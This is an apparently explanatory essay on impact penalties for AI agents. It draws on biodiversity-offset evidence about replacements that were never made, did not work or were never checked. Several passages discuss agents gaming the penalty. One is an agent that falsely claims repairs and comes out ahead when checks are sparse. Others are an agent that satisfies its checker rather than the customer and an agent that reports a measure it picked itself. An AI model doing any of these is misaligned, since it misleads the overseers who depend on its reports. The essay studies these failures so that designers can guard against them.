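$$v \cong w \quad\text{if and only if}\quad V_v = V_w$$

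The impact penalty then depends on how much the AI changes the probability of any such list. If *X* is the event that the AI is switched on, one version is

$$R = \max_{w} \left|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\right|$$

Some grouping of this kind is unavoidable. Switching on any machine moves a few atoms, so if every atom counted, no world with the AI would match a world without it. Not even a perfect undo would count as an equal replacement, since a restored file leaves slightly different traces on the disk.

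Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The individual variables don't have to matter to anyone, because the purpose is to ensure that a very powerful AI can't take over the world without disturbing at least some of them. Nobody has to measure them precisely either, because the AI only has to estimate how it would affect them.

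This kind of list is suited to detecting catastrophes but is almost useless for judging compensation. The air pressure in Dhaka would probably be the same whether the house had vase A, vase B or neither, so the agent wouldn't be penalized for breaking A and would have no reason to supply B. Under the same formula, the agent would gain by replacing A if the designer added the number of whole vases in the house to the list. That gain would disappear if the designer also added whether the owner's grandmother made the vase.

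Armstrong and Levinstein have a second proposal that starts from what people might want. It takes a large set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible goals and looks for the one that the AI affects most. Leaving out a further term for other facts about the world, the penalty is

$$R = \max_{u'\in\,\mathcal{U}} \left|\mathbb{E}(u' \mid X) - \mathbb{E}(u' \mid \neg X)\right|$$

This resembles attainable utility, except that it takes the largest change instead of the average. Suppose there are 100 goals, each worth up to 1 point, and only one depends on having vase A, while the other 99 can be met equally well with vase A or vase B. Swapping A for B gives an average change of 0.01 and a maximum change of 1. A loss that matters a great deal to one person therefore barely affects the average when other people don't mind, but it counts in full under the maximum, and no gain to anyone else reduces it.

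But the maximum can be too strict, because almost any act ruins some imaginable goal, such as keeping a particular speck of dust where it is. The set must therefore contain only goals that people might really have. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest asking an AI to select them, which would in effect let that AI decide what counts as equal.

For everyday tasks, the thing's owner is a better judge. A designer can begin with a detailed description, under which hardly any replacement counts as equal, and drop a distinction only when the owner has agreed that it doesn't matter. An office might tell its agent that any meeting room with a screen will do, but that a meeting with a particular client can't be swapped for another. The agent will sometimes have to ask, and it won't get credit for some good replacements. These drawbacks are small compared with the danger of a coarse description, under which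 the agent can destroy something valuable without penalty.

### Who gains, and whether a copy is enough

An exchange can balance by every feature on the list and still be unfair if the gain goes to someone other than the person harmed. Philosophers discuss this problem as moral offsetting. In *Doing Good Better* (2015), William MacAskill contrasts two cases. Someone who takes a flight and pays to prevent an equal amount of carbon emissions can claim to have harmed nobody, if the payment works, because the atmosphere contains no more carbon than it otherwise would. Someone who eats meat and pays for a campaign that persuades others to eat less of it may save as many animals as they harm, but the animals saved are not the ones they ate.

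A total can mislead badly when it ignores which people are affected, as when the agent in the cancer example kills other people to cancel out the lives it saved. In an ordinary office, an agent might delete one customer's photographs and compensate by giving another customer free storage. Wetland trades have the same problem. Salzman and Ruhl point out that the lost marsh may have protected many people from floods, while the restored one protects few.

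The designer can respond by tracking gains and losses separately for each person. The agent then gets credit for a gain only if it goes to the person who suffered the loss, and only up to the size of that loss. Good practice for biodiversity offsets includes a similar safeguard, which the OECD calls the no-worse-off principle. Under this principle, the people affected by a development and its offset should end up at least as well off as before. The agent will sometimes be unable to identify or reach the people it has harmed, and it should then get no credit.

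Separate accounts aren't always necessary. Carbon dioxide mixes in the atmosphere, so a ton has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, and some office resources work the same way. If an agent fills ten gigabytes of a shared disk and clears ten gigabytes of its own old files from it, nobody has less space than before. Vases, photographs and appointments belong to particular people, so the objection applies to them in full.

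The other objection concerns the copy itself. Robert Elliot's essay *Faking Nature* (1982) begins with a company that wants to mine sand dunes and promises to restore them afterwards. Elliot argues that the restored dunes would not be worth as much as the old ones, even if nobody could tell them apart. A perfect forgery of a painting is worth less than the original because somebody else made it at another time. Elliot thinks the value of a wild place likewise depends partly on how it came about, and no company can restore that history. The argument applies to undoing as well as compensation, because the restored dunes would be in the same place as the old ones.

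For many things, origin doesn't matter. Nobody minds which copy of a spreadsheet they open, as long as the contents and access rights are the same. Where origin does matter, the designer can include it among the features, and then no new vase will equal the one the grandmother made. That is the right result, because the owner would agree. Elliot also allows that turning a barren landscape into a richer one may be good, even if the result is artificial. So a copy can be worth having even if it is worth less than the original, which is a reason to give partial credit rather than none.

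The designer can't rely on the agent to notice when an object's origin matters. An agent digitizing an archive might scan each letter perfectly and then shred it to save space. If the description of the archive covers only the words, the scans count as equal replacements, even though historians can no longer examine the ink.

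## Checking whether replacements are delivered

Even if the owner of a broken vase agrees that a new one would be just as good, someone still has to deliver it. A promised replacement can go wrong in four ways: it may never be made, it may not work, it may give the owner only what they would have had anyway, or nobody may check it, so the owner can't tell whether it failed. All four problems are common in biodiversity offsets, and each needs a different kind of check.

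### A review of 32 studies

*The ecological outcomes of biodiversity offsets under "no net loss" policies* reviews English-language, peer-reviewed studies, published since 2003, of what offsets achieved. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues screened 15,715 articles, read 418 in full and kept 32, from five countries. Those 32 cover more than 300,000 hectares of offsets, only about 2% of the known offset area worldwide.

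Some of the studies judge a whole policy and others judge single offsets. Counting each policy or offset once gives 48 assessments:

| Outcome | Assessments |
|---|---|
| Achieved no net loss | 17 |
| Did not achieve it | 15 |
| Achieved it on some measures but not others | 8 |
| Impossible to judge | 8 |

The 17 successes are 35% of all 48 assessments, or 43% of the 40 that could be judged. The other eight reported only whether offsets met their permit conditions, such as a limit on invasive plants. An offset can meet every condition and still provide less than the development destroyed.

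All but one of the successes involved wetlands, where half of the assessments with a clear result found no net loss. None of the four forest studies did, although about two-thirds of the world's offsets are in forests. Nor did any of the six studies of offsets that protect existing habitat instead of creating or restoring it. About a fifth of offsets include some protection of this kind.

Many of the wetland successes were also judged by a crude measure. Seven evaluations of whole offset programs reported no net loss, but all seven measured only the area of habitat. They show that the programs added at least as many hectares as developers destroyed, but not that the new marsh was as good as the old. Where researchers compared habitat quality, the offset sites tended to be worse.

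The success rate of "about a third" is a share of assessments, not of land area. Sixteen of the 48 assessments come from one study of Canadian streams, where the replacement habitat totals 1.7 hectares. An Australian program with more than 83,000 hectares of offsets counts as a single assessment.

Zu Ermgassen and colleagues also examined the design of eight studies that compared individual offsets with the damaged site or a similar one. Only three met all their criteria. In the other five, the weaknesses included researchers visiting the sites only once or comparing them with measurements at least five years older. One of the three sound studies found that artificial bat roosts near Bath had worked for one species and failed for another. The other two, of a created wetland in Virginia and protected cockatoo habitat in Western Australia, found a net loss. Three studies are too few to prove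 that weaker methods produce more favorable results, but they give no reason to think the true success rate is higher than a third.

### Replacements that were never made

Since 1986, Canada's policy has required developers who destroy fish habitat to create or improve enough habitat elsewhere to make up for it. Quigley and Harper, in *Compliance with Fisheries Act Section 35(2) Authorisations*, checked whether developers had done so. They worked for Fisheries and Oceans Canada, the department that issues the permits. They picked 52 permits at random from those issued between 1994 and 1997 and measured the sites in 2000 and 2001.

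The projects added up to a net gain in habitat on paper, but 67% of them caused a net loss. In 86% of cases, the developer destroyed more habitat than the permit allowed, created less than it required, or both. The average project caused a net loss of 2,103 square metres. Quigley and Harper estimate that the average loss would have been 8,627 square metres without the department's involvement. By that estimate, the policy prevented about three-quarters of the damage but still missed its target.

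Part of the trouble came from the permits. In 37% of them, the area given in the text contradicted the area in the attached drawing, which gave the developer more room to choose. Some replacements also did harm. Badly built culverts, weirs that fish could not pass and channels that ran dry destroyed thousands of square metres of habitat in many cases, far more than the damage they were supposed to make up for. An agent's repairs can also do new damage, for instance if it reinstalls a whole program to replace one missing file and wipes the user's settings. Whoever checks a repair therefore has to look for new damage as well as the promised gain.

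Projects that an official had inspected in the field had fewer additional violations. This is only a correlation, and the sites officials chose to visit may have differed in other ways. But staff could have done much more inspection, since habitat staff spent 1.7% of their working time on monitoring and 1.3% on enforcement.

A more recent English audit found a similar shortfall. For *Lost Nature*, Chapman, Tait and Postlethwaite (2024) walked every street of 42 new housing estates, containing 5,935 houses, with the planning documents. They looked for the trees, ponds, hedges and nest boxes that developers had agreed to provide under legally binding conditions. Only about half of the features were there, and only a third if trees are excluded. According to the University of Sheffield's *New housing developments failing to protect wildlife*, 75% of the bird and bat boxes were missing, as were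 83% of the hedgehog highways (gaps that let hedgehogs pass between gardens) and all the insect boxes.

Wild Justice, a campaign group, commissioned the audit. The estates were not a random sample of the country, because the researchers chose five local authorities that had put all the necessary documents online. If councils with good records also enforce their conditions better, compliance could be worse nationally. The method is hard to dispute, because whether a bat box is missing doesn't depend on who pays for the visit, but it can't show whether bats use the boxes that were installed.

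### Replacements that did not work

Quigley and Harper's companion audit, *Effectiveness of Fish Habitat Compensation in Canada in Achieving No Net Loss*, tested whether the new habitat was as productive as the old. They selected 16 river projects at random and compared the damaged and replacement habitat with undisturbed stretches nearby. At each site they measured fish, invertebrates, the film of algae on the riverbed and the plants along the bank, then multiplied the results by area.

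Ten of the 16 projects had a net loss. The obvious explanation was that developers had built too little, so Quigley and Harper recalculated the results as if every project had replaced exactly the area it damaged, and again as if every project had replaced twice that area:

| Area replaced | Net gain | No net loss | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Equal to the area damaged | 0 | 9 | 7 |
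| Twice the area damaged | 5 | 8 | 3 |

Seven projects would still have fallen short if the new habitat had matched the old in area, because each square metre of it supported less life. Three of them would have fallen short even with double the area. Full compliance with the permits would therefore not have been enough. For example, developers had often planted bare riverbanks without asking why nothing grew there already.

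Quigley and Harper also suspect that some projects in the middle column were really losses. They recorded no net loss when a statistical test found no clear difference, but rivers vary so much that these tests detect only large differences. A designer who checks an agent's replacements faces the same problem, since a quick test may find no difference only because it is too weak to detect one.

An Australian road project is a clearer case, because the builder delivered everything it had promised. Widening the Hume Highway between Sydney and Melbourne destroyed trees containing an estimated 587 hollows, where birds and marsupials nest. The road authority put up 587 nest boxes, which were meant to benefit three threatened species: the superb parrot, the brown treecreeper and the squirrel glider, a small marsupial.

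For *The anatomy of a failed offset* (2017), Lindenmayer, Crane and colleagues monitored 324 of the boxes for four years and made 2,485 checks. The other boxes were too dangerous to reach, often because they were close to traffic. Superb parrots never used a box, and brown treecreepers used two. The researchers recorded squirrel gliders seven times, only once in a box designed for gliders.

Low use of the boxes alone doesn't prove they failed, because the animals might have used few of the old hollows either. Surveys were done before the trees were felled, but the researchers were not given the data, so they relied on studies of similar woodland. Superb parrots there nested in 4.7% of trees with hollows, and squirrel gliders used about 10% of the large old trees within their range. Gliders used no more than 2.1% of the highway boxes they could enter in any survey. All three species lived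 nearby, so the boxes were not simply in the wrong region.

The comparison is indirect, and other researchers have had more success with boxes for squirrel gliders. Lindenmayer and colleagues suggest that poor installation may partly explain the difference, since contractors had attached many boxes badly to thin trees. In four years, 27 of the 324 boxes became useless, mostly because they fell down or were apparently stolen. The boxes were supposed to last until new hollows formed, which takes decades.

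Occupancy was easy to count but was weak evidence of whether the boxes helped the animals that had lost their homes. In every survey, between 45% and 65% of the boxes contained an animal or signs of one, which a less careful study could have reported as a success. But the occupants were mainly common possums, yellow-footed antechinuses (a common small marsupial), and pests such as black rats and feral honeybees.

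The road authority had still met its obligation, because its permit required only that it install the boxes, not that they work. The program cost about 200,000 Australian dollars. Lindenmayer and colleagues estimate that an effective one, with five times as many boxes and 90 years of checks and replacements, would have cost about 12.2 million, or 60 times as much. A rule that gives credit for installation therefore favors the cheaper program, even though it is ineffective.

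### Gains that would have happened anyway

Suppose a company pays to protect a forest, and the forest is still standing ten years later. This is a gain only if somebody would otherwise have cut it down. The requirement that a credited gain would not have happened anyway is called additionality, and nobody can check it by looking at the forest alone.

The usual method is to find similar land that received no protection and compare the two. Suppose the protected forest was losing 20 hectares a year before the project and loses 5 a year afterwards. The company might claim 15 hectares a year. But if similar forest nearby also went from 20 to 12 over the same period, perhaps because crop prices fell, then 8 of those 15 hectares would probably have survived without the project:

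$$\text{additional gain} = (20-5) - (20-12) = 7$$

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It depends on finding similar land that followed the same trend as the project area before the project began.

Gains often prove smaller than claimed under this kind of test. Maron and colleagues report that offsets which protect existing vegetation have produced little or no additional gain in the Australian states of New South Wales and Victoria. Over ten years, landholders in New South Wales protected almost four hectares for every hectare they cleared, but protecting bushland that nobody was about to clear saves very little. Regulators had commonly assumed that vegetation was disappearing faster than it was, and developers sometimes have reasons to encourage that assumption.

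Some credited gains may even be negative. Certain Californian sites that sell credits for protecting threatened species may have prevented improvements that would otherwise have happened. Gains can also be overcounted when several developers are subject to the same rules. If whoever would have destroyed the forest would have had to pay for an offset, the loss would have been made good anyway, and protecting the forest adds nothing overall.

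Forest carbon credits show how far delivery can fall short of what was promised. A project earns credits by preventing deforestation, and each one is supposed to represent a ton of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere. Buyers use the credits to offset their own emissions. Maron and colleagues cite independent evaluations suggesting that shortfalls of 75% or more are common. With a 75% shortfall, a company that emits 100 tons and buys 100 credits has offset only 25 tons.

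The projects may still have done some good. Forest protection paid for with carbon credits generally does about as much good as ordinary protected areas. If a donor had paid for the projects, saving a quarter of the expected forest would have been a disappointing but real benefit. The harm comes from using the claimed savings to permit an equal amount of damage. An impact penalty that gives credit for compensation has the same weakness, because credit for an overstated repair cancels the penalty for damage that is still there.

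### Offsets that worked

The best-documented success also depended on protecting existing forest. The Ambatovy nickel and cobalt mine in Madagascar destroyed or badly degraded 2,064 hectares of rainforest. To make up for this, the company paid to protect four other forests, where small farmers were clearing land for crops.

Devenish, Desbureaux and colleagues (2022), in *On track to achieve no net loss of forest*, used satellite data to check the result. They divided the region into squares 30 metres across and matched squares in the protected forests with unprotected ones that faced similar pressure from farmers. They compared deforestation in the two groups before and after protection began. They estimate that by January 2020 the four sites together had saved 1,644 hectares, 79% of what the mine had destroyed. At that rate the company would have made up the whole loss by the end of 2021.

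The uncertainty is wide, from 33% to 151% of the loss. Two of the four sites clearly reduced deforestation and a third had no detectable effect. The fourth could not be judged on its own because its forest and the matched forest had followed different trends before the project started. Studies like this involve many arbitrary choices, such as how close a match has to be, so Devenish and colleagues repeated the analysis with 116 sets of choices. The overall reduction held up in 106 of them. They also looked for signs that farmers had moved to land within 10 kilometres of the protected sites, and found none.

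These checks make it hard to attribute the result to the choice of method, but they cover only forest area. The satellite data don't show whether the mine's rare species survive in the other forests. The mine also attracted workers from other parts of the country, who may have increased the demand for charcoal and farmland. If so, the mine caused some of the deforestation in the comparison areas, and the offsets prevented less deforestation than the comparison suggests. Local people lost access to land and forest products, and those in four villages studied earlier did not think the company's help had made up for the loss. The forests also have to stay protected after the company leaves, probably in the 2040s.

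Other successful offsets created far more habitat than was lost. At Sydney's Olympic Park, the developer destroyed about a third of a hectare of habitat used by a threatened frog and created 6.5 hectares in its place, about 19 times as much. The frog population held up. In the review by zu Ermgassen and colleagues, seven of the 11 individual offsets that created or restored more area than was damaged succeeded on every measure, compared with two of the other 12. Much of that difference comes from the Canadian streams, where the researchers multiplied the results by area, so larger sites almost automatically scored higher.

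American wetland offsets do better on additionality than most offsets. Most of the wetland area they added would probably not have appeared without them. But that area fell short of the losses by an average of 1,600 acres a year, and nobody could assess its quality.

Other conservation work often falls short too. Maron and colleagues mention an analysis in which about a third of conservation actions of all kinds had no demonstrated benefit. Protected areas in Costa Rica prevented deforestation on about 10% of their land over 37 years. Nobody calls that a failure, because no one had cleared an equal amount of forest to be offset by the protection. Devenish and colleagues compared Ambatovy's offsets in Madagascar with 136 other conservation projects, and the offsets outperformed 97% of them at reducing deforestation. They speculate that a measurable target and a rich company's funding helped.

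### Repairs that nobody checked

There are no results for most offsets. The 32 studies in the 2019 review cover 2% of the known offset area, and only one had a robust estimate of what would have happened without the policy.

England's biodiversity net gain rules, in force since February 2024, are a large current test of whether replacements are delivered. Natural England's *Biodiversity Net Gain (BNG) Evaluation Report* (2026) concludes that the procedures are working and that ecology now comes up earlier in planning, but too few developments have been finished to judge the effect on nature. The evidence comes from a survey, 14 focus groups and 30 interviews, which can show whether people find the rules useful but not whether habitats such as meadows have grown.

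The rules may make it hard to check, even later, whether the replacement habitat was delivered. When a developer buys biodiversity units from a landowner elsewhere, a legal agreement protects the new habitat and a public register records it. According to the Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery's *Building for nature* (2025), most gains on the development site itself need neither; only those large enough to count as significant do. Developers must first try to make the gains on site, and many can meet the whole requirement there. By June 2025 they had bought less than 2% of the land that owners had registered. Much of the promised gain is therefore due on the kind of housing estate where the *Lost Nature* audit found half the features missing.

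According to an official audit reported in Construction Management's *Government rushed BNG implementation without long-term strategy*, Defra does not plan to monitor centrally how well local authorities enforce either kind of gain. A study of the first year by the consultancy eftec (2025) also found signs that developers were misusing an exemption meant for projects with very little effect on habitat. Wrongly exempted projects never appear in the accounts, so even a perfect inspection of registered offsets would miss them.

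Between 2001 and 2011, wetland banks in Florida restored 58,575 hectares, but the state still lost a net 5,600 hectares of wetland a year. One likely reason is that federal law doesn't cover every wetland. An agent's account of its effects could likewise be accurate about the repairs but leave out some of the damage.

In 2018, Canada's fisheries minister promised better enforcement and a public registry after researchers complained that they had to file formal information requests to find out what had happened to each project, according to the American Fisheries Society's *Changes to the Fisheries Act of Canada*.

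### Credit for measured results

The one-third success rate in ecology can't be used to estimate how often an agent's replacements would work. It comes from a small and uneven set of streams, wetlands and forests, and an office agent doesn't have to wait for habitat to grow. Software provides little evidence to use instead, since Hapuarachchi's survey found no product that could compensate for an agent's effects in an outside system. The way the failures arise does carry over to agents, because it depends on what the rule rewards.

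Suppose a shop's customer-service agent wrongly cancels an order and offers the customer a voucher, which the shop accepts as a fair replacement. The agent writes "voucher sent" in its log.

| What may have happened | What a checker has to find out |
|---|---|
| The email bounced | Whether the voucher reached the customer's account |
| The voucher arrived, but the code fails at the checkout | Whether a test purchase with the code goes through |
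| The code works, but every customer got one that week | What similar customers received without any mistake |
| Nobody looked | Nothing yet, so the agent gets no credit |

If the loss is worth *L*, the customer's measured gain is *G*, and the gain they would have had anyway is $G_0$, the credit should be

$$K = \min\{L,\; \max(0,\; G-G_0)\}$$

For a lost order worth 30 euros, a working voucher for 30 euros earns full credit. If every customer was getting 10 euros that week and the 30 includes that 10, the agent earns credit only for the 20 it added. The cap at *L* stops the agent from building up surplus credit that it could use to offset other damage.

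In principle, the inaction baseline accounts for additionality. A voucher that the customer would have received anyway is already part of the baseline, so it doesn't bring the actual state closer to it. Under the starting-state baseline, the same voucher would appear to come from the agent. In practice, somebody still has to estimate what would have happened without the agent, which is easier in software than in ecology. The shop can look at thousands of similar customers whose orders the agent never touched, or withhold an automatic voucher from a random few, whereas Devenish and colleagues had to search for comparable forest by satellite.

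As with an undo, someone other than the agent should do the measuring. Who pays for it matters less. The road authority funded the monitoring of its own nest boxes, and the university researchers still reported that the boxes had failed. Their work was limited by missing data about the hollows before the trees came down. Anyone checking an agent's replacements needs an independent record of the earlier state and a measure of success that the agent did not choose. An agent that picked its own measure might report how many vouchers it had sent, much as someone could have reported how many nest boxes were occupied.

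Checking an agent's claims differs from checking a developer's in speed and scale. A field visit to a river takes days, while a program can test a voucher code in a second, so a designer can often check every claim. But an agent can also make thousands of claims a day, some about things that only a person can judge, such as whether an apology satisfied a customer. An agent trained on the checker's verdict may also learn to satisfy the checker instead of the customer. A developer with one set of inspectors has less opportunity to do this.

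When checking every claim would take too many resources, a designer can check a random sample. Suppose a genuine repair earns the agent 10 points of credit and takes 2 points of effort, leaving it with 8, and that unchecked claims receive full credit. If the designer checks one claim in ten, an agent that only pretends to repair keeps its credit nine times out of ten and averages 9 points, so it does better than an honest agent. It does worse once the designer checks more than one claim in five. If the designer also deducts 30 points for each false claim it catches, checking more than one in twenty is enough. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues note that offset laws rarely allow such fines, which may help explain why developers complied so poorly.

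The fine should apply to false claims, not to honest failures. If an agent tries to replace something and reports that the replacement doesn't work, it should get no credit. If it were also fined, it would do better to leave the customer with nothing or to hide the result.

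## Charging for delay and for the risk that repair fails

A replacement can pass every check and still arrive months late, leaving the owner without the original or the replacement in the meantime. A repair can also fail after it has been checked. Ecologists deal with both problems by asking developers to provide more habitat than they destroyed. An impact penalty can also penalize an agent for delay and failure, but one well-known version doesn't penalize damage that the agent repairs before the task ends.

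### The area between two lines

The interim loss is the harm between the damage and the end of the repair. On a graph of a habitat's condition over time, a flat line shows what the condition would have been without the damage. A second line drops when the damage happens and climbs back as the habitat recovers. The interim loss is the area between the two lines.

Suppose an oil spill kills everything on 10 hectares of salt marsh, which then recovers fully at a steady rate over 20 years. The loss falls steadily from 10 hectares to zero, so the interim loss is ½ × 10 × 20 = 100 hectare-years. That is as much as losing five hectares completely for 20 years, even though the marsh ends up as good as it was.

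If the marsh recovers to only 77% of its old condition in those 20 years and then stops improving, the loss by then is 123 hectare-years. Each later year adds another 2.3, so the total after a century is 307 hectare-years, most of it lost after the marsh already looked repaired.

### How far ecosystems recover, and how fast

The 77% average comes from *Structural and Functional Loss in Restored Wetland Ecosystems* (Moreno-Mateos, Power and colleagues, 2012), which used data from 124 studies to compare 621 restored or newly created wetlands with 556 less disturbed ones. The numbers and variety of plants and animals recovered to 77% of the level in the comparison wetlands. Chemical functions, such as storing carbon and cycling nitrogen, had reached 74% after 50 to 100 years.

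Different parts of a wetland recovered at different speeds. Birds, fish and other vertebrates were close to normal within five years, and invertebrates within five to ten. Plants took about 30 years. After 20 years, the soil held only half as much carbon as soil in the comparison wetlands. Wetlands in cold places recovered slowest, with chemical functions at 53% of normal after 50 years, while those connected to rivers or tides recovered much better.

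The long-term figures rest on little data. The 74% comes from seven wetlands, and only three sites had records of plants and animals after a century. Moreno-Mateos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the wetlands were still recovering slowly or had settled into a different state. The interim loss is finite in the first case and grows without limit in the second.

A later study covered forests, grasslands, rivers, lakes and seas as well. Moreno-Mateos, Barbier and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropogenic ecosystem disturbance and the recovery debt*, used 3,816 measurements from 348 studies and 3,035 sampling plots. Their "recovery debt" is the interim loss over the period that researchers observed. If a measure such as the number of birds rises exponentially from $X_s$ to $X_e$, and its undisturbed level is $X_r$, the average debt per year is

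$$X_r - \frac{X_e - X_s}{\ln(X_e/X_s)}$$

A forest that starts with 20% of its normal birds and ends with 80% has had 43% on average, so its debt is 57% a year. Across all the data, recovering ecosystems had a yearly debt of 46 to 51% in the abundance of plants and animals, 27 to 33% in species diversity, 32 to 42% in carbon cycling and 31 to 41% in nitrogen cycling.

These figures probably overstate the losses. In more than a third of the measurements, the damaged site started above the undisturbed level, and the researchers converted each high value into an equivalent low one. If a healthy lake has 100 units of algae and a polluted one has 125, the polluted lake goes into the calculation as 80. Elo, Haapalehto and colleagues (2017), in *What does the recovery debt really measure?*, objected that the result measures how far a site deviates from the undisturbed level, not how much it has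 lost. Too much algae may well be damage, but it isn't a loss of algae. The designer of an impact penalty also has to choose whether to count only losses or all changes.

Jones and Schmitz were more hopeful in *Rapid Recovery of Damaged Ecosystems* (2009). They drew on 240 studies and concluded that ecosystems can recover much faster than the centuries or millennia some had predicted. Their average recovery times ranged from about 10 to 40 years, but those averages cover only the measurements that had recovered by the end of a study, about half of the total.

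The best recent evidence is *Biodiversity resilience in a tropical rainforest* (Metz, Farwig and colleagues, 2026), which studied 62 plots of farmland, regrowing forest and old forest in Ecuador and recorded 16 groups of organisms, from bacteria to trees. Within 30 years, abundance and diversity had returned to more than 90% of their old-forest levels, but the mix of species was only about 75% similar to that of old forest. On former pasture, the median time for a group to reach 90% of its old-forest level was 21 years for diversity and 77 years for the mix of species. A regulator who counted species would therefore stop charging for the interim loss decades before the original mix of species returned. The region is still about three-quarters forest, so animals and seeds had only a short way to travel, and recovery may be slower where less forest remains.

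### Extra habitat for the interim

Under American law, public agencies can make whoever caused an oil spill pay for the interim loss as well as for restoring the damaged place. They often calculate the amount with habitat equivalency analysis. NOAA's *Habitat equivalency analysis* (2000), an overview by the US agency for oceans and coasts, gives the principle as making up for past losses with additional habitat of the same type. Agencies have used the method for spills, ship groundings and toxic waste sites.

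Baker, Domanski and colleagues (2020), in *Restoration Scaling Approaches to Addressing Ecological Injury*, give the standard formula for the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{t=0} \frac{A\,(E^B_t - E^I_t)}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here $A$ is the damaged area. $E^B_t$ is the share of its normal services, such as feeding fish or filtering water, that the habitat would have provided in year *t* without the spill, and $E^I_t$ is the share it actually provides. The discount rate $r$, which the agencies set at 3%, gives later years less weight.

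Discounting reduces the loss from the oiled marsh from 100 hectare-years to about 84. Suppose each hectare of new marsh provides no services for five years and then 75% of normal services for 50 years. Without discounting, that hectare would provide 37.5 hectare-years, but at 3% it provides only 17.1 because the gains come so late. The company therefore owes 84 ÷ 17.1, or about 4.9 hectares of new marsh, in addition to letting the original 10 recover. Without discounting, it would owe only 2.7.

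An economist argues in Pannell Discussions' *436. Environmental offsets 4. Time lags* that a scheme which doesn't discount late benefits doesn't fully make up for the damage. There is a strong case for some discounting, since a fish that needs the marsh this year gains nothing from a marsh in 2050. The choice of exactly 3%, which nearly doubled the company's bill, is harder to justify.

The method also treats one service as a substitute for another, so more fish can make up for fewer birds. Baker and colleagues say that practitioners often use professional judgment to combine different kinds of harm into one percentage. The calculation for the marsh also assumed that the new habitat would succeed.

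### Multipliers

Many offset rules cover both delay and possible failure with a multiplier, which is the number of hectares that a developer must restore for each hectare it destroys. Suppose the destroyed habitat is gone for good, and the replacement reaches the same quality after *T* years if it succeeds, which has a probability of *p*. The discounted gain then equals the loss, on average, when the multiplier is

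$$M = \frac{(1+r)^T}{p}$$

With a delay of 20 years, a discount rate of 3% and a 40% chance of failure, *M* is 1.81 ÷ 0.6, or about 3. England's time multipliers, such as 0.837 for five years, work the same way in reverse and correspond to a discount of 3.5% a year.

Multipliers grow quickly with the delay:

| Delay | 90% chance of success | 60% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
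| 20 years | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 50 years | 4.9 | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| 100 years | 21 | 32 | 64 |

At a 3% discount rate, a developer who clears 10 hectares of old forest would have to plant 320 hectares if the replacement takes a century and has a 60% chance of success. Few developers could find that much land, so the multiplier works as a ban. That may be the right outcome, but the multiplier depends heavily on the discount rate. The factor for a century's delay is 2.7 at 1%, 19 at 3% and 131 at 5%. A regulator who wants to protect old forest does better to forbid clearing it than to rely on a multiplier that would fall by six-sevenths if the rate dropped from 3% to 1%.

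The formula also balances losses and gains only on average. If the developer restores one site of three times the lost area, there is still a 40% chance that it provides nothing. Four separate sites, each large enough to replace the loss alone, reduce the chance of total failure to less than 3% if they fail independently. With the 20-year delay, this requires a multiplier of about 7. If a single drought would kill all four, the chance of total failure is 40% again, and adding land in the same region does not reduce it.

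Moreno-Mateos and colleagues argue that a larger area of less functional habitat is also poor compensation when the shortfall in function lasts for decades. For example, a parrot that nests in tree hollows can't nest in saplings, however many are planted.

A designer can apply the same arithmetic to the credit an agent gets for repairs. An agent that has broken one vase can't sensibly mend three, but if similar repairs last only 60% of the time, the designer can return 60% of the penalty when the agent finishes gluing. The agent then has a reason to repair the vase and a stronger reason not to break it.

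### Releasing credit in stages

Requiring the repair before allowing the damage removes the delay altogether. American mitigation banks partly do this. A company restores a wetland and sells credits to developers who damage wetlands elsewhere. Regulators release the credits for sale as the site meets its ecological targets. In a hypothetical bank of 100 credits, the company might be allowed to sell 20 when the water returns to its natural level, 40 more when native plants cover most of the site, and the last 40 after five good years. If the plants die, the company can't sell the remaining credits.

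*Permanence Risks to Biodiversity and Nature-Based Carbon Offsets* (Dhond, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2026) lists the other safeguards. The company must permanently restrict how the land is used, set money aside in a bond or endowment, and monitor the site for at least five years.

Five years is short compared with the recovery times above. Staged release is only as good as its last target. If that target is for birds, every credit could be released while the plants are still 25 years from recovery and the soil holds half its carbon. Dhond and colleagues mention several stream restoration projects in which the number of fish species fell back to its old level within seven years.

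Gains also need to last as long as the damage, a requirement ecologists call permanence. Dhond and colleagues reviewed 137 studies of biodiversity and carbon offsets and sorted the threats into 33 types. Institutional weaknesses such as missing data, broken rules or poor management came up most often, in 77% of the studies, while 34% reported physical threats. These percentages reflect what researchers wrote about, so they don't measure how often each threat destroys an offset. Since 2020, fire has been the most frequently reported threat.

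California's forest carbon program shows how hard it is to insure against such losses. Projects contribute 8% to 20% of their credits to a shared reserve, which has to cover losses for 100 years. Wildfires have already used up nearly a fifth of it. Part of the reserve is for bankruptcies, but nobody checks whether the project owners are creditworthy, and a bankrupt owner can escape its obligations.

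Some carbon schemes instead give credit for each year that a ton stays out of the air. If a forest burns after 20 years, the credit for those 20 years still stands. Critics reply that long-term warming depends on total emissions, so storing carbon temporarily doesn't cancel a permanent release. Dhond and colleagues consider crediting by the year generally unsuitable for biodiversity.

An agent's repair can also fail later. The agent may restore a setting that the next automatic update changes back, or recover a file that the nightly synchronization overwrites. A designer can copy the mitigation banks by returning half of the penalty when the file is recovered and the other half if it is still intact after the next synchronization. The wait is usually a day instead of 30 years, and in a simulation the designer can skip ahead to the result. But an agent whose task has ended may not be there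 to receive the second half, so training episodes have to continue until the last check.

### A running charge and a refunded charge

A designer who uses an impact penalty must also choose when to apply it. Suppose a warehouse robot stacks pallets in front of a fire exit during an eight-hour shift to save some driving. The deviation is 1 while the exit is blocked and 0 while it is clear.

With a running charge, the agent pays for every step on which the deviation remains. The penalty in Krakovna and colleagues works like this under the starting-state and inaction baselines. If $d_t$ is the deviation after step *t*, the total over *T* steps is

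$$\beta\,(d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_T)$$

This is the interim loss multiplied by $\beta$. Ecologists sometimes calculate interim loss the same way. For example, *Resilience to Hurricanes Is High in Mangrove Blue Carbon Forests* (2025) added up the yearly shortfalls in the carbon exchange of Florida mangroves over four years after a storm.

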